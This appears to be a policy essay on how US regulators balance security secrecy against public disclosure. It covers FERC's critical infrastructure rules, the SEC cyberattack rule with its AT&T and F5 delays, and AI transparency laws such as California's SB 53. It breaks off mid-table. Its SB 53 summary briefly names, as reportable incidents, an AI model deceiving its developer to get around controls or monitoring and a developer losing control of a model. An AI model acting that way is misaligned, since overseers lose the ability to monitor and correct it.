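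Unlike visitors to a chemical reading room, CEII recipients need a reason for access and can't tell their neighbors what the file says, but they get a copy to work from. The CEII system therefore suits engineers, consultants and academics much better than reporters or community groups, who usually want to inform others.

FERC received about 200 CEII requests a year before the 2016 rule, more than twice the number of visits to the chemical reading rooms at the time. The requesters included utilities, pipeline companies, dam developers, researchers, landowners and public-interest groups. FERC did not report in the 2016 rule how many requests it refused, so the 2002 refusal rate can't be compared with a later one.

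FERC withholds some documents even from people willing to sign a nondisclosure agreement. By 2005 it had refused to release certain information about attacks on tankers carrying liquefied natural gas, because it judged that the harm from a leak would outweigh any requester's need.

### Companies' own labels

The company that files a document decides whether to mark it as CEII. It must justify the label and supply a public version with the sensitive parts removed. FERC then withholds the marked version from the public, usually without checking whether the label is right, and rules on the label when somebody asks for the document. In 2016 FERC was receiving more than 7,000 such filings a year and said that reviewing each one on arrival would be too much work.

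The Hydropower Reform Coalition's *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information (CEII)* says that dam owners regularly marked compliance reports, project maps and cross-sections as CEII. The coalition, which represents conservation and recreation groups, warns that companies could use the label to hide embarrassing facts. It also objects to owners' right to comment on who should see their documents, and says that at least one owner, which it does not name, used this right to shut out opponents in a dispute over natural resources.

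When FERC asked in 2005 whether filers were misusing the label, most of those who answered the question said they knew of no problem. They were mainly energy companies and their trade associations, which do the labeling.

A company seeking permission to sell power at market prices has to show that it does not dominate its region, partly through a study of how much power rivals could bring in from outside. The American Public Power Association and the Transmission Access Policy Study Group, which represent electricity buyers and public utilities, objected that companies were marking entire studies as critical energy infrastructure information (CEII). Opponents had 21 days to respond to an application, but getting access to the study could take 30 days or more.

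A security label could therefore keep a company's critics from checking its claims about competition until the deadline had passed. FERC agreed that some claims might be too broad. It offered to consider extensions case by case and said it might audit some filings.

Delays continued. In 2016 public-interest groups told FERC that it often took four to six months to get data from Form 715, on which utilities report detailed models of their transmission systems. These data had been public before 2001. FERC said it tried to meet FOIA's deadlines but that they were not binding for CEII requests.

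### Why FERC needed a statute

The 2003 system gave FERC no new power to refuse a FOIA request, so every CEII document had to fit an existing exemption. FERC relied on exemptions 2, 4 and 7. Exemption 4 covers business information, and exemption 7 protects certain law enforcement records, including those whose release could endanger someone's life. Exemption 2 covers an agency's "internal personnel rules and practices", but in October 2001 the Justice Department had told agencies that they could stretch it to cover assessments of a facility's vulnerability.

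In 2011 the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy*. Glen Milner, a Puget Sound resident, had asked for maps showing how far an explosion at a naval ammunition depot might reach, information similar to a chemical plant's worst-case scenario. The Navy refused under exemption 2. The Court ruled 8–1 that the exemption covers only personnel matters, such as hiring and employee relations. The justices noted that the government could try other exemptions or ask Congress for a new one.

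FERC could still invoke exemptions 4 and 7, but both were open to challenge. In comments on FERC's 2002 proposal, state regulators had argued that a terrorist attack is not the kind of competitive harm that exemption 4 is meant to prevent. Other critics questioned whether engineering files counted as law enforcement records under exemption 7.

Press reports in 2014 added to the pressure. In February *The Wall Street Journal* described how gunmen had disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, the year before. In March it reported that, according to an internal FERC analysis, losing just nine important substations could black out most of the country, but it did not name them. Utility trade groups later told FERC that Congress had acted after what many considered an improper disclosure of CEII by a former commissioner.

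The reports alarmed utilities, but publicity may also have improved security. In March 2014, a month after the *Journal*'s account of the shooting, FERC ordered the industry to write mandatory standards for protecting important substations from physical attack. Senators had also been pressing for this, so the order can't be attributed to the press alone.

Congress put the new secrecy provisions in a highway bill, the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act of December 2015. The Act exempts CEII from FOIA directly, so FERC no longer has to rely on exemptions written for other purposes. It also bars state and local governments from releasing CEII under their own disclosure laws. FERC and the Secretary of Energy can each designate information as CEII, and the Department of Energy (2018) proposed procedures for its own designations.

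The Act covers FERC's existing category and adds a new one for the high-voltage grid. The new definition omits the four conditions, and FERC acknowledged that it might cover information the old definition did not. However, FERC must separate the sensitive parts of a document from the rest where feasible, and people can challenge a designation in court.

The Act also limits a designation to five years unless FERC renews it. But under the 2016 rule, a document stays non-public after its designation expires until the Coordinator decides to remove the label, and people who already hold copies must keep them confidential. Companies had asked FERC to renew designations automatically or to protect pipeline documents for as long as the pipeline operates. FERC refused because the Act requires a specific decision each time. Even so, a document that nobody requests stays non-public, as it would have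 under automatic renewal.

FERC employees and contractors who knowingly and willfully leak CEII can lose their jobs and be referred for prosecution. FERC refers suspected leaks by its own commissioners to the Energy Department's inspector general. Outsiders who break a non-disclosure agreement may face civil penalties. Trade groups wanted FERC to set these at up to $1 million per violation per day, but FERC declined to specify an amount. Companies can still share their own information with anyone.

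### Naming utilities that broke security rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes standards for the power grid, including some on cybersecurity, and enforces them under FERC's supervision. When a utility violates a cybersecurity standard, NERC sends FERC a notice of penalty that describes the violation, the repairs and any weaknesses the violation created. NERC published redacted versions of these notices without the utility's name. In early 2019, for example, it announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations by a company it did not identify.

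In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed a compromise in a white paper. NERC would publish the utility's name, the standard it had broken and the size of the penalty, but keep the technical details secret.

Five utility associations opposed the plan. In comments quoted by Utility Dive, they accepted that transparency "may hold some value to the public" but said it could also help malicious actors. An attacker who knows which utility has broken a security rule knows where to look for weaknesses, and might infer from several penalties against the same company that its security is generally poor.

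The argument for naming utilities is much the same as the argument for the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). If customers, investors and state regulators don't know which utilities broke the rules, they can't press those utilities to improve or tell whether NERC is lenient with some companies. Unlike the TRI, however, the plan could point attackers to a weakness that still existed.

In September 2020 the two staffs abandoned their proposal in a second white paper. S&P Global (2020) reported that they had concluded the security risks of disclosure outweighed any benefits of transparency. They decided to treat the whole notice as CEII, and NERC stopped posting even the redacted versions, so people who had asked for the names got less information than before.

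Here secrecy did spread from engineering details to information that helps the public hold companies accountable, such as a company's name and the size of its fine. In 2016 trade groups asked FERC to presume that all information about compliance with reliability standards was CEII, arguing that harmless facts could become dangerous in combination, another version of the aggregation problem. FERC rejected the request as "unduly broad and inconsistent with the FAST Act", because the presumption could protect information that wasn't critical. But in 2020 its staff accepted much the same secrecy for information about cybersecurity penalties.

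The groups' positions also depended on whose information was involved. In 2005, the American Public Power Association and the Transmission Access Policy Study Group complained that other companies used the CEII label too freely. In 2019, both were among the five associations that opposed naming violators.

NERC could have met part of the security objection by naming utilities only after they had fixed the weakness, as the NRC's rules allow for security findings at nuclear plants. This would not have removed the concern about companies with a long record of violations, but customers and regulators have the most reason to know about those companies.

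FERC staff still publish general lessons from their security audits, most recently in a report on the 2026 audits. These reports can help utilities avoid common mistakes, but they don't pressure any particular company.

### Pipelines, dams and the San Bruno explosion

Before September 2001, anyone could search the Department of Transportation's National Pipeline Mapping System. Davis notes that the *Austin American-Statesman* relied on it for an award-winning investigation of pipeline dangers, published that July. The government restricted the system soon after the attacks and has restored only part of it. The public version now shows pipelines one county at a time.

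A gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, California, on September 9, 2010. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. Davis argues that secrecy may have worsened the explosion because PG&E tried to cover up its mistakes.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that rising pressure had ruptured a badly welded section of pipe installed in 1956. PG&E's records wrongly described that section as seamless, so a public map based on company data would not have revealed the defect. The investigators also blamed the company's poor inspection program and weak oversight by regulators. These findings do not support the claim that restrictions on public data caused the explosion.

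PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas, partly because the line had no automatic or remotely controlled shutoff valves near the break. The delay made the fire worse, but it was a failure of equipment and emergency planning. A jury convicted the company in 2016 of obstructing the investigation, but that concealment happened after the explosion and could not have made it worse.

Davis's argument holds up better if it is narrowed to the claim that firefighters needed better information about pipelines. The safety board recommended that the government require pipeline companies to give local emergency services details of their lines, including diameter, pressure and how far an explosion could reach. Companies could have supplied this information directly, without a public map.

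Public access to dam data is more mixed. Davis writes that information on the safety and condition of dams was fairly easy to get before 2001, including from the National Inventory of Dams, which covers about 90,000 dams. By 2021, federal and state rules kept inspection results and condition ratings from the public in many places. The Army Corps of Engineers, which runs the inventory, has since put condition ratings for many dams online.

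FERC restricts inundation information, the same kind of facts disputed at the Oconee nuclear plant. People living below a dam need to know whether a flood would reach them and how quickly. They don't need the dam's design drawings, so FERC could release a simple flood map and withhold the drawings. An attacker could use the map to choose a dam but would learn little from it about how to breach one.

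### The 2026 petition for tighter rules

FERC has not revised its CEII rule since 2016, according to Indicated ISO/RTOs and Indicated Transmission Owners' *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026). Six regional grid operators, two of them Canadian, and eight utilities filed the petition on June 2, 2026. They asked FERC to hold a conference or gather comments, and then write stronger rules.

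The petitioners mainly object that the rule protects only information that FERC holds or has designated. Grid operators constantly exchange similar data with power companies, developers and consultants under agreements that vary by region. A careful operator gains little from its own precautions if someone can get the same data from a neighboring operator with weaker rules. The petitioners want a standard agreement that requires recipients to confirm they use specific protections, such as encryption and access controls.

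Demand for the data is growing. The New York grid operator alone has recently handled between 1,421 and 2,461 requests a year, mostly from developers who want to connect new projects. That is at least seven times the number FERC reported for itself in 2016. The petitioners also worry that attackers could use artificial intelligence to combine many minor disclosures into something dangerous.

The threat the petitioners describe is mostly hacking. In 2022 criminals stole transmission data and models from Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm that works for utilities. That theft supports the petitioners' request for better security at companies that hold CEII. They also want FERC to demand more detailed reasons from members of the public who request CEII, and to refer those people to the grid operator first. They offer much less evidence for these changes, and describe no case in which someone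 obtained a document through FERC's request system and leaked it or used it in an attack.

The absence of known misuse could mean that the screening works, that few attackers would apply under their own names, or that attackers don't need the documents. The gunmen near San Jose, for example, shot at equipment visible from outside the fence. Davis goes too far in concluding from Russian hacking of computers at US nuclear plants that secrecy "protects nobody", because a detailed grid model might still be useful to hackers who got in by another route.

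Even the petitioners warn that overly strict rules could become "harmful barriers to entry and innovation". Developers and transmission planners need the data quickly, and university researchers use them to make the grid safer and more reliable.

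## Public companies: national-security delays in reporting cyberattacks

The regulators of chemical plants, reactors and power grids mostly withdrew information that was already public. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, instead adopted a new rule requiring public companies to announce serious cyberattacks within days. The rule lets the Attorney General delay an announcement that would endanger national security or public safety. These delays last weeks or months, whereas the restrictions on chemical plants' worst-case scenarios have lasted since 1999.

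### What a company must announce

The commissioners adopted the rule by three votes to two (Associated Press, 2023), and it took effect that December. A company that discovers an attack must first decide whether it is "material". An attack is material if reasonable shareholders would be likely to consider it important to their investment decisions, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *SEC Cyber Reporting Mandates*. If the attack is material, the company has four business days to file a Form 8-K, which companies use to report major events that can't wait for their next regular report. The company uses Item 1.05 of the form to describe the attack's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company's business and finances. Anyone can read the filing in the SEC's online database.

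The four-day deadline starts when the company decides that the attack is material, not when the attack occurs or is discovered. The company can therefore investigate first, but the SEC does not allow it to delay the decision unreasonably.

Materiality measures importance to shareholders, not danger to others. A theft of medical records could seriously harm patients without mattering much to the shareholders of a very large company. Customers can also learn from the filings, but the SEC wrote the rule for investors, so the rule serves the public's right to know less directly than the 1986 chemical law does.

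A company may leave out technical details of its systems, their weaknesses and its planned response if publishing them would hinder repairs. The security objection was therefore mostly about timing. Intruders learn from an early announcement that the victim has noticed them, and the announcement may prompt other criminals to look for the same flaw before anyone has fixed it.

### How the delay provision entered the rule

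The SEC's original proposal, from March 2022, did not let companies delay reporting a cyberattack for national-security reasons. The agency received more than 100 comments. *Companies Respond to SEC's Proposed Cybersecurity Disclosure Framework*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists exceptions for law enforcement and national security among the eight main issues.

Business groups made several of the requests. The technology trade group ITI wanted safe harbors for national security, law enforcement and cybersecurity, according to ExecutiveGov. A committee of finance executives wanted companies to have more control over the timing. It proposed that a company delaying its announcement would notify the SEC confidentially and then discuss with the agency when to publish, according to FEI Daily's *CCR Responds to SEC Proposal on Cybersecurity Risk Management*.

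Senator Rob Portman of Ohio, the senior Republican on the Senate homeland security committee, warned that criminals would exploit detailed public reports. He suggested an exemption for law enforcement investigations. Seven other senators supported the SEC's proposal, according to FindKnowDo's *Commenters Weigh SEC's Proposed Cybersecurity Disclosures for Public Issuers*.

Investors wanted prompt disclosure. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, warned that a lack of timely disclosure "exposes investors and the community at large to potential harm", according to an SEC statement on the final rule. State securities regulators complained that the SEC's earlier guidance had not produced clear and consistent reports. The SEC compromised mainly with companies and security agencies, and the right-to-know groups that had fought over chemical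 plants were not central to this dispute.

The SEC's final rule narrowed what companies had to report. It also dropped a requirement to say whether they had fixed the problem, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*. It added the delay but gave the decision to the Attorney General rather than the company.

Commissioner Jaime Lizárraga, who supported the rule, called the delay "sufficiently narrow" and said it balanced the interests of investors and the Justice Department (Lizarraga (2023)). Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented, saying that getting approval within four days would be "quite a feat" (Peirce (2023)). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the rule "ignores the role of national security agencies" (Howard (2023)). That overstates the problem, since the Attorney General decides whether to allow a delay, though with very little time to do so.

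The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* objected that neither change addressed the risk of alerting attackers to unpatched flaws. The Justice Department partly addressed this objection when it explained how it would decide on delays.

### The Justice Department's test

The Department of Justice (2023) issued its guidelines on December 12, six days before the rule took effect. For a company to delay disclosure, the Attorney General must find that disclosure poses "a substantial risk to national security or public safety". The department mainly asks whether the disclosure, rather than the attack, creates the danger.

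For example, an attack that shuts down a hospital chain's computers may put patients in danger, but telling investors would probably add little to that danger, so the company would have to file on time. But if the intruders were still in the system and likely to destroy records once they knew they had been noticed, the announcement itself could cause harm.

The Justice Department expects few attacks to qualify for a delay. It thinks companies can usually describe an attack in terms general enough to be safe, and that prompt disclosure often benefits investors, public safety and national security. In 2000, the department viewed publishing chemical data much less favorably.

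A company may be able to identify three kinds of danger itself:

- The attackers apparently used a technique with no well-known defense, such as a software flaw that has no patch, and the announcement could lead to more attacks.
- The attack mainly affected a system holding sensitive government information, and the announcement would leave the system or the information open to further attack.
- The company is repairing critical infrastructure, and revealing that it knows about the attack would undermine the repairs.

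Government agencies are more likely to know about other dangers:

- The announcement could reveal a confidential source or sensitive information about national security or law enforcement.
- The government is planning to arrest the attackers, seize their servers or disrupt them in some other way, and the announcement could spoil the operation.
- The government is carrying out or knows about repairs to critical infrastructure that the announcement would undermine.

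An agency that knows of such a danger can propose a delay, but the company has to agree to it.

This test is stricter than the NRC's 2004 standard, which covered anything that could be useful to a terrorist. But it doesn't specify how the Justice Department should weigh what the public would lose from a delay. Keeping quiet about a software flaw may stop new attackers from finding it, but it may also stop the software's users from protecting themselves.

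### The timeline for one invented attack

Suppose an invented company, Harbor Controls, sells software that water utilities use to run their pumps. On February 22, 2027, it discovers that intruders have exploited an unknown flaw in the software. The Justice Department encourages companies to contact the FBI even before they decide whether an attack is material. According to the accounting firm KPMG, SEC staff have said that consulting the department about a delay does not necessarily make an attack material. Harbor can therefore call the FBI without triggering the four-day reporting deadline.

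| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2 | Harbor decides that the attack is material and immediately asks the FBI for a delay |
| Monday, March 8 | The Form 8-K is due unless the Attorney General has notified the SEC in writing of a delay determination |
| Wednesday, March 31 | Harbor should request any second delay by this date, five business days before the first one ends |
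| Wednesday, April 7 | The first delay ends, up to 30 days after the original deadline |
| Friday, May 7 | The second delay ends, after up to 30 more days |
| Tuesday, July 6 | The final delay ends, after up to 60 more days |

In its request, Harbor describes the attack, the systems affected, any suspected attackers and the state of repairs. It must also give the date, time and time zone of its decision that the attack was material. Wiley Rein's lawyers warn that the FBI will not process a request unless the company submits it at the same time as it makes that decision. The FBI checks its own records, consults other agencies and sends the Justice Department an evaluation. The Attorney General or a designated official then decides whether to allow the delay.

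If the department doesn't answer by March 8, Harbor has to file, just as if the department had refused. Under the guidelines, an agency that disagrees with a refusal can send the department more information, but the guidelines don't describe an appeal process for the company. Harbor could still keep its announcement general, without the technical details of the flaw. The department can also approve a partial delay, so Harbor might have to announce when the attack happened but not how.

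The department can approve shorter periods than those in the table, and can end a delay early if the danger passes. Each extension needs a new written finding, and the last 60 days also require "extraordinary circumstances" and a risk to national security. If the only danger were to the safety of people who drink the water, the delay would end by May 7. The department's guidelines mention public safety for the last 60 days too, but the SEC's rule does not. After July 6, Harbor could further delay its report only if the Attorney General said more time was necessary and the SEC issued an order allowing it.

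Under this system, secrecy ends if officials do nothing. At FERC, by contrast, a restricted document stays non-public until an official removes the label.

### AT&T's delay in 2024

Two companies have reported using the provision. The first was AT&T, which learned on April 19, 2024, that a hacker claimed to have copied its call logs. AT&T concluded that intruders had taken files from its workspace on another company's cloud platform between April 14 and April 25, so the theft continued for several days after the company learned of the claim.

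AT&T said in its Form 8-K, which the tracking site Board Cybersecurity (2024) reproduces, that the files held records of calls and texts by nearly all its wireless customers. The records covered six months of 2022 and one day in January 2023. They showed which numbers had contacted each other, how often, and the total length of their calls for a day or month. Some also identified the cell sites involved. The files omitted names and the content of calls and texts, but AT&T acknowledged that people can often match a number to a name with public online tools.

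The Justice Department determined on May 9, and again on June 5, that a delay was warranted. AT&T filed on July 12, 84 days after it learned of the hacker's claim and 64 days after the first determination. Sixty-four days is slightly longer than two 30-day delay periods, but those periods run from the original filing deadline. If that deadline was May 13, for example, AT&T could have waited until July 12.

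In its filing, AT&T gave no reason for the delay, but it said it was helping law enforcement try to arrest those involved and understood that at least one arrest had been made. A delay for that purpose would fit the category for operations against attackers. The delay may have helped investigators, but the arrest alone doesn't show that it did. The hackers had already claimed the theft in April, so they could have expected an investigation.

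The public lost about two months' warning. Call records can reveal who a person's doctor, lawyer or partner is, and cell-site data can show roughly where the person was. Most customers could have done little about calls they had made two years earlier, but someone hiding from a violent partner, or a journalist protecting a source, might have wanted to take precautions.

In an August letter to the Attorney General, Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa asked why the Justice Department had delayed disclosure for nearly two months (Grassley (2024)). He wrote that the breach affected more than 90 million people and might include data from federal agencies, and he asked whether the department was one of them. If it was, the department had a stronger security reason for a delay, but it was also deciding when the public would learn about a breach of its own records.

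The breach involved nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers, but the company reported no material effect on its operations and did not expect one on its finances. Materiality is a test designed for shareholders, so it may reveal little about the harm to everyone else.

### F5's delay in 2025

F5 makes products that manage and protect traffic to other organizations' websites and applications. According to its Form 8-K, the Justice Department approved a delay in disclosing a cyberattack on the company on September 12, 2025 (F5 (2025)). F5 announced the attack 33 days later, on October 15. A single 30-day delay would explain that date if the filing was originally due on September 15.

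F5 attributed the attack to a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor", and the intruders stole source code for its BIG-IP products. Internet scans found more than 260,000 exposed F5 systems worldwide, according to an alert from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, *F5 Security Incident* (2025). F5's October security update covered 44 newly listed vulnerabilities. On the day of the announcement, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered other agencies to review their F5 products, as Senator Bill Cassidy noted in a letter to the company.

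The security reason for delay is easier to see here than in AT&T's case. Stolen source code can help attackers find flaws, and a flaw in F5's products could expose the organizations that use them. If the patches weren't ready in September, an announcement then might have encouraged other hackers to look for flaws that customers could not yet fix.

But the thieves already had the code, and during the delay, customers who hadn't heard about the theft had no special reason to search their F5 systems for intruders or disconnect the ones they could do without. F5's announcement doesn't show how many new attacks the delay prevented or how much it helped the original thieves, so we can't tell from it whether the delay reduced the overall danger.

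Investors also traded F5's shares for a month without information that the company and the government had. Glancy Law's *F5, Inc*, a notice seeking clients for a shareholder lawsuit, covers people who bought shares between October 28, 2024 and October 27, 2025. That period began almost a year before the delay, so the delay can't be the whole basis for the claims.

### The missing count

There may have been other delays. A company cannot announce a delay while it is in effect without defeating its purpose, and the delay provision does not require the company to mention the delay when it later files. The Justice Department does not appear to publish how many requests it receives, approves or refuses.

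ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules* counts 26 filings under Item 1.05 between December 2023 and early 2025, and AT&T's is the only reported delay from that period. This suggests that delays are rare, as the SEC intended. The AT&T and F5 cases also show that the Justice Department can sometimes decide in time, despite Peirce's doubts. But without the number of refusals, outsiders can't tell whether the department turns down weak requests or fails to answer good ones before the deadline. FERC, by contrast, reported how many requests for restricted documents it refused in 2002.

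### A ransomware gang's complaint to the SEC

Ransomware gangs break into a company's network, lock or steal its data and demand payment. In November 2023, before the SEC's disclosure rule took effect, a gang called AlphV filed a complaint with the agency against one of its victims, the financial software company MeridianLink, for failing to disclose the attack. The *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA) and four other trade groups cites the complaint as an example of extortionists using the rule against their victims.

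The complaint came about a month too early, because companies did not have to report under Item 1.05 until December 18. The tactic could still frighten a company that has missed a deadline or is deciding whether an attack is material. But once a company has disclosed the attack in a filing, the gang can no longer threaten to report it for staying silent.

Repealing the rule would remove this threat but not the more common threat to publish stolen data. According to FGS Global's *As SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules Change*, attackers took data in 80% of the ransomware cases in a study of more than 800 cyber incidents from 2025.

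### The campaign to repeal the rule

In May 2025, SIFMA and the other four groups, which represent banks and securities firms, asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. The banking groups had lobbied against the rule before the SEC adopted it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Banks Urge SEC to Repeal Cyber Disclosure Rule*. They repeated the request in April 2026, when SEC chairman Paul Atkins was reviewing the agency's disclosure rules. That letter, SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), also asks the SEC to repeal Item 106, which requires companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risks.

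The groups say that financial institutions already face at least 10 confidential federal requirements to report cyberattacks. A public filing within four business days can alert the attackers before CISA and other agencies have warned potential victims. This argument supports tiered access, in which regulators learn first, much as California requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. It is most persuasive for banks, which have regulators who can act on the reports. Many other public companies aren't supervised as closely, and customers and shareholders learn nothing from a confidential report.

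The groups also consider the delay provision too narrow and complicated. A company has to explain the attack to federal agencies while it is still trying to understand and stop it, and small firms may not have the staff for this. A government shutdown could slow the agencies. Most state laws on data breaches have broader delays for law enforcement. These are reasonable concerns about a four-day process, but in the 2026 letter the groups describe no case in which an announcement caused harm after the government refused a request for delay or answered too late.

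The groups also blame the rule for confusion. Some companies filed under Item 1.05 before they knew whether an attack was material, and some filed while saying they expected no material effect. In May 2024 a senior SEC official told companies to use the item only for material attacks. Companies have since reported cyberattacks in about 50 filings under Item 8.01, an optional category, while filings under Item 1.05 fell by more than half in 2025. The groups conclude that Item 1.05 is unnecessary, but the shift may show only that companies followed the official's advice to stop using it for immaterial attacks.

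The groups also complain that companies must make public statements before they know the facts, which may expose them to shareholder lawsuits or give insurers a reason to deny coverage. That risk is real during an investigation. However, the groups say companies must commit to a "remediation status" in these filings, among other things, and the SEC had removed that requirement from the final rule.

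Their argument against Item 106 is a version of the aggregation problem. They say that descriptions of many companies' defenses, and of the officers responsible, together give attackers a searchable guide for impersonating staff and looking for gaps. They also say the descriptions have become too similar to tell investors much. Both could be true, since an officer's job title may help a fraudster but not a shareholder. But the more generic the descriptions are, the less they are likely to reveal about a particular company's defenses.

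If the SEC repealed Item 1.05, companies would still have to disclose material information under the SEC's general rules, and could announce attacks sooner under Item 8.01. They would no longer have a fixed deadline, so they would not need the Attorney General to extend it. A company could often decide for itself to keep quiet on security grounds, without a government finding, a time limit or a notice to the SEC.

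SEC commissioners Peirce and Mark Uyeda have concerns similar to the groups', according to DLA Piper's *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2025). The agency has also moved to cut other disclosure requirements. In May 2026 it proposed to rescind its rules on climate risks, which had never taken effect, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). In November it proposed to reduce the burden of reporting executives' pay, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

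Enforcement of the cybersecurity rules has weakened too. The software vendor Vaquill AI (2026) reports that the SEC's best-known cybersecurity case, against the software company SolarWinds, was dismissed in November 2025. The SEC listed no new actions over cybersecurity disclosures in its fiscal 2025 results.

Item 1.05 appeared to still be in force at the start of December 2026, and the SEC had made no known proposal to repeal it or change its delay provision.

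## AI developers: redactions and incident reports under transparency laws

California's law on advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on January 1, 2026. Like the SEC's cyberattack rule, it created new disclosures and included exceptions from the start. But an AI developer can decide on its own to remove something from its published safety documents, while a public company needs a finding from the US Attorney General to delay reporting a cyberattack.

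### What developers must publish

SB 53's main duties apply to a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started to, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each of these companies must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it every year. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including:

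- the thresholds it uses to decide that a model could be dangerous
- the safeguards it then applies
- its use of outside assessors
- its protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model
- the risks of using its own models internally.

If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

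A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The Act leaves the amount of detail largely to the company. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". An earlier version of the bill required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Under the final version, a company can leave a good deal out of its framework without redacting anything.

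### The redaction clause

A developer may redact its published documents where "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

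Suppose a developer finds that certain prompts get its model to give dangerous advice about viruses. It could black out the prompts on public-safety grounds and explain that the missing passage lists prompts that defeated a safeguard. Readers would know that the safeguard had failed, but not how to repeat the failure. The developer could say less if it decided that even this explanation would help an attacker.

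The Act doesn't require officials to approve redactions in advance, and it has no procedure for giving them the full text or for anyone to challenge a redaction. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and an unnecessary redaction would arguably make a document noncompliant. The five-year rule preserves the evidence for such a case, but the attorney general would first have to suspect that a redaction was unnecessary, and only the company can read the redacted text. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company it applies to.

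FERC also lets companies apply their own secrecy labels, but it holds the complete document and can check the label when somebody requests the document. California does not receive the complete document or any request that would prompt it to check the redactions.

### Reports that go only to the state

Large developers send some information to California's Office of Emergency Services instead of publishing it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

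Developers must also report critical safety incidents. The law recognizes four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

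The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state.

The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share incident reports with the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain these reports, the internal-use summaries or employees' reports of wrongdoing under the California Public Records Act. Lawmakers justified these exemptions by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

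That is a good reason to keep a report confidential while the danger lasts. But the exemption has no end date, so the report stays exempt after the developer has fixed the problem. The NRC, by contrast, can consider releasing a plant's security findings at that point.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. Readers may learn the number and kinds of incidents, but not which companies had them, so the report cannot put pressure on particular companies the way the Toxics Release Inventory did.

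### Who bargained over SB 53

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The earlier bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, according to Mission Local (2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, included independent audits starting in 2030 in a draft of SB 53, but the final law left them out. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

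Industry critics said SB 53 would force companies to file needless paperwork and reveal trade secrets, and would add to a patchwork of state laws, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. In a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains a much narrower version of this idea, which lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents.

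Anthropic endorsed the law, citing its flexibility and its exemptions for smaller companies. Anthropic and other large developers had already published safety policies voluntarily, and Anthropic argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning the practice as competition increased. The law guaranteed the public some disclosure, but it left developers broad control over the content and did not require audits.

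### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The redaction clause in the amended text (New York State Senate) is almost identical to California's. An earlier version would have let the state's attorney general and homeland security division request the unredacted document, according to *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025). The amended text dropped this provision, which was one of the state's few checks on redactions.

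New York could restore that check through a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will administer the law and may consider rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The law also requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase that does not appear in the equivalent part of the California law.

Illinois followed in 2026 with a similar law that adds independent audits. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest and on the publication of their reports. An auditor checking compliance would have a reason to ask for the company's unredacted framework.

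| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
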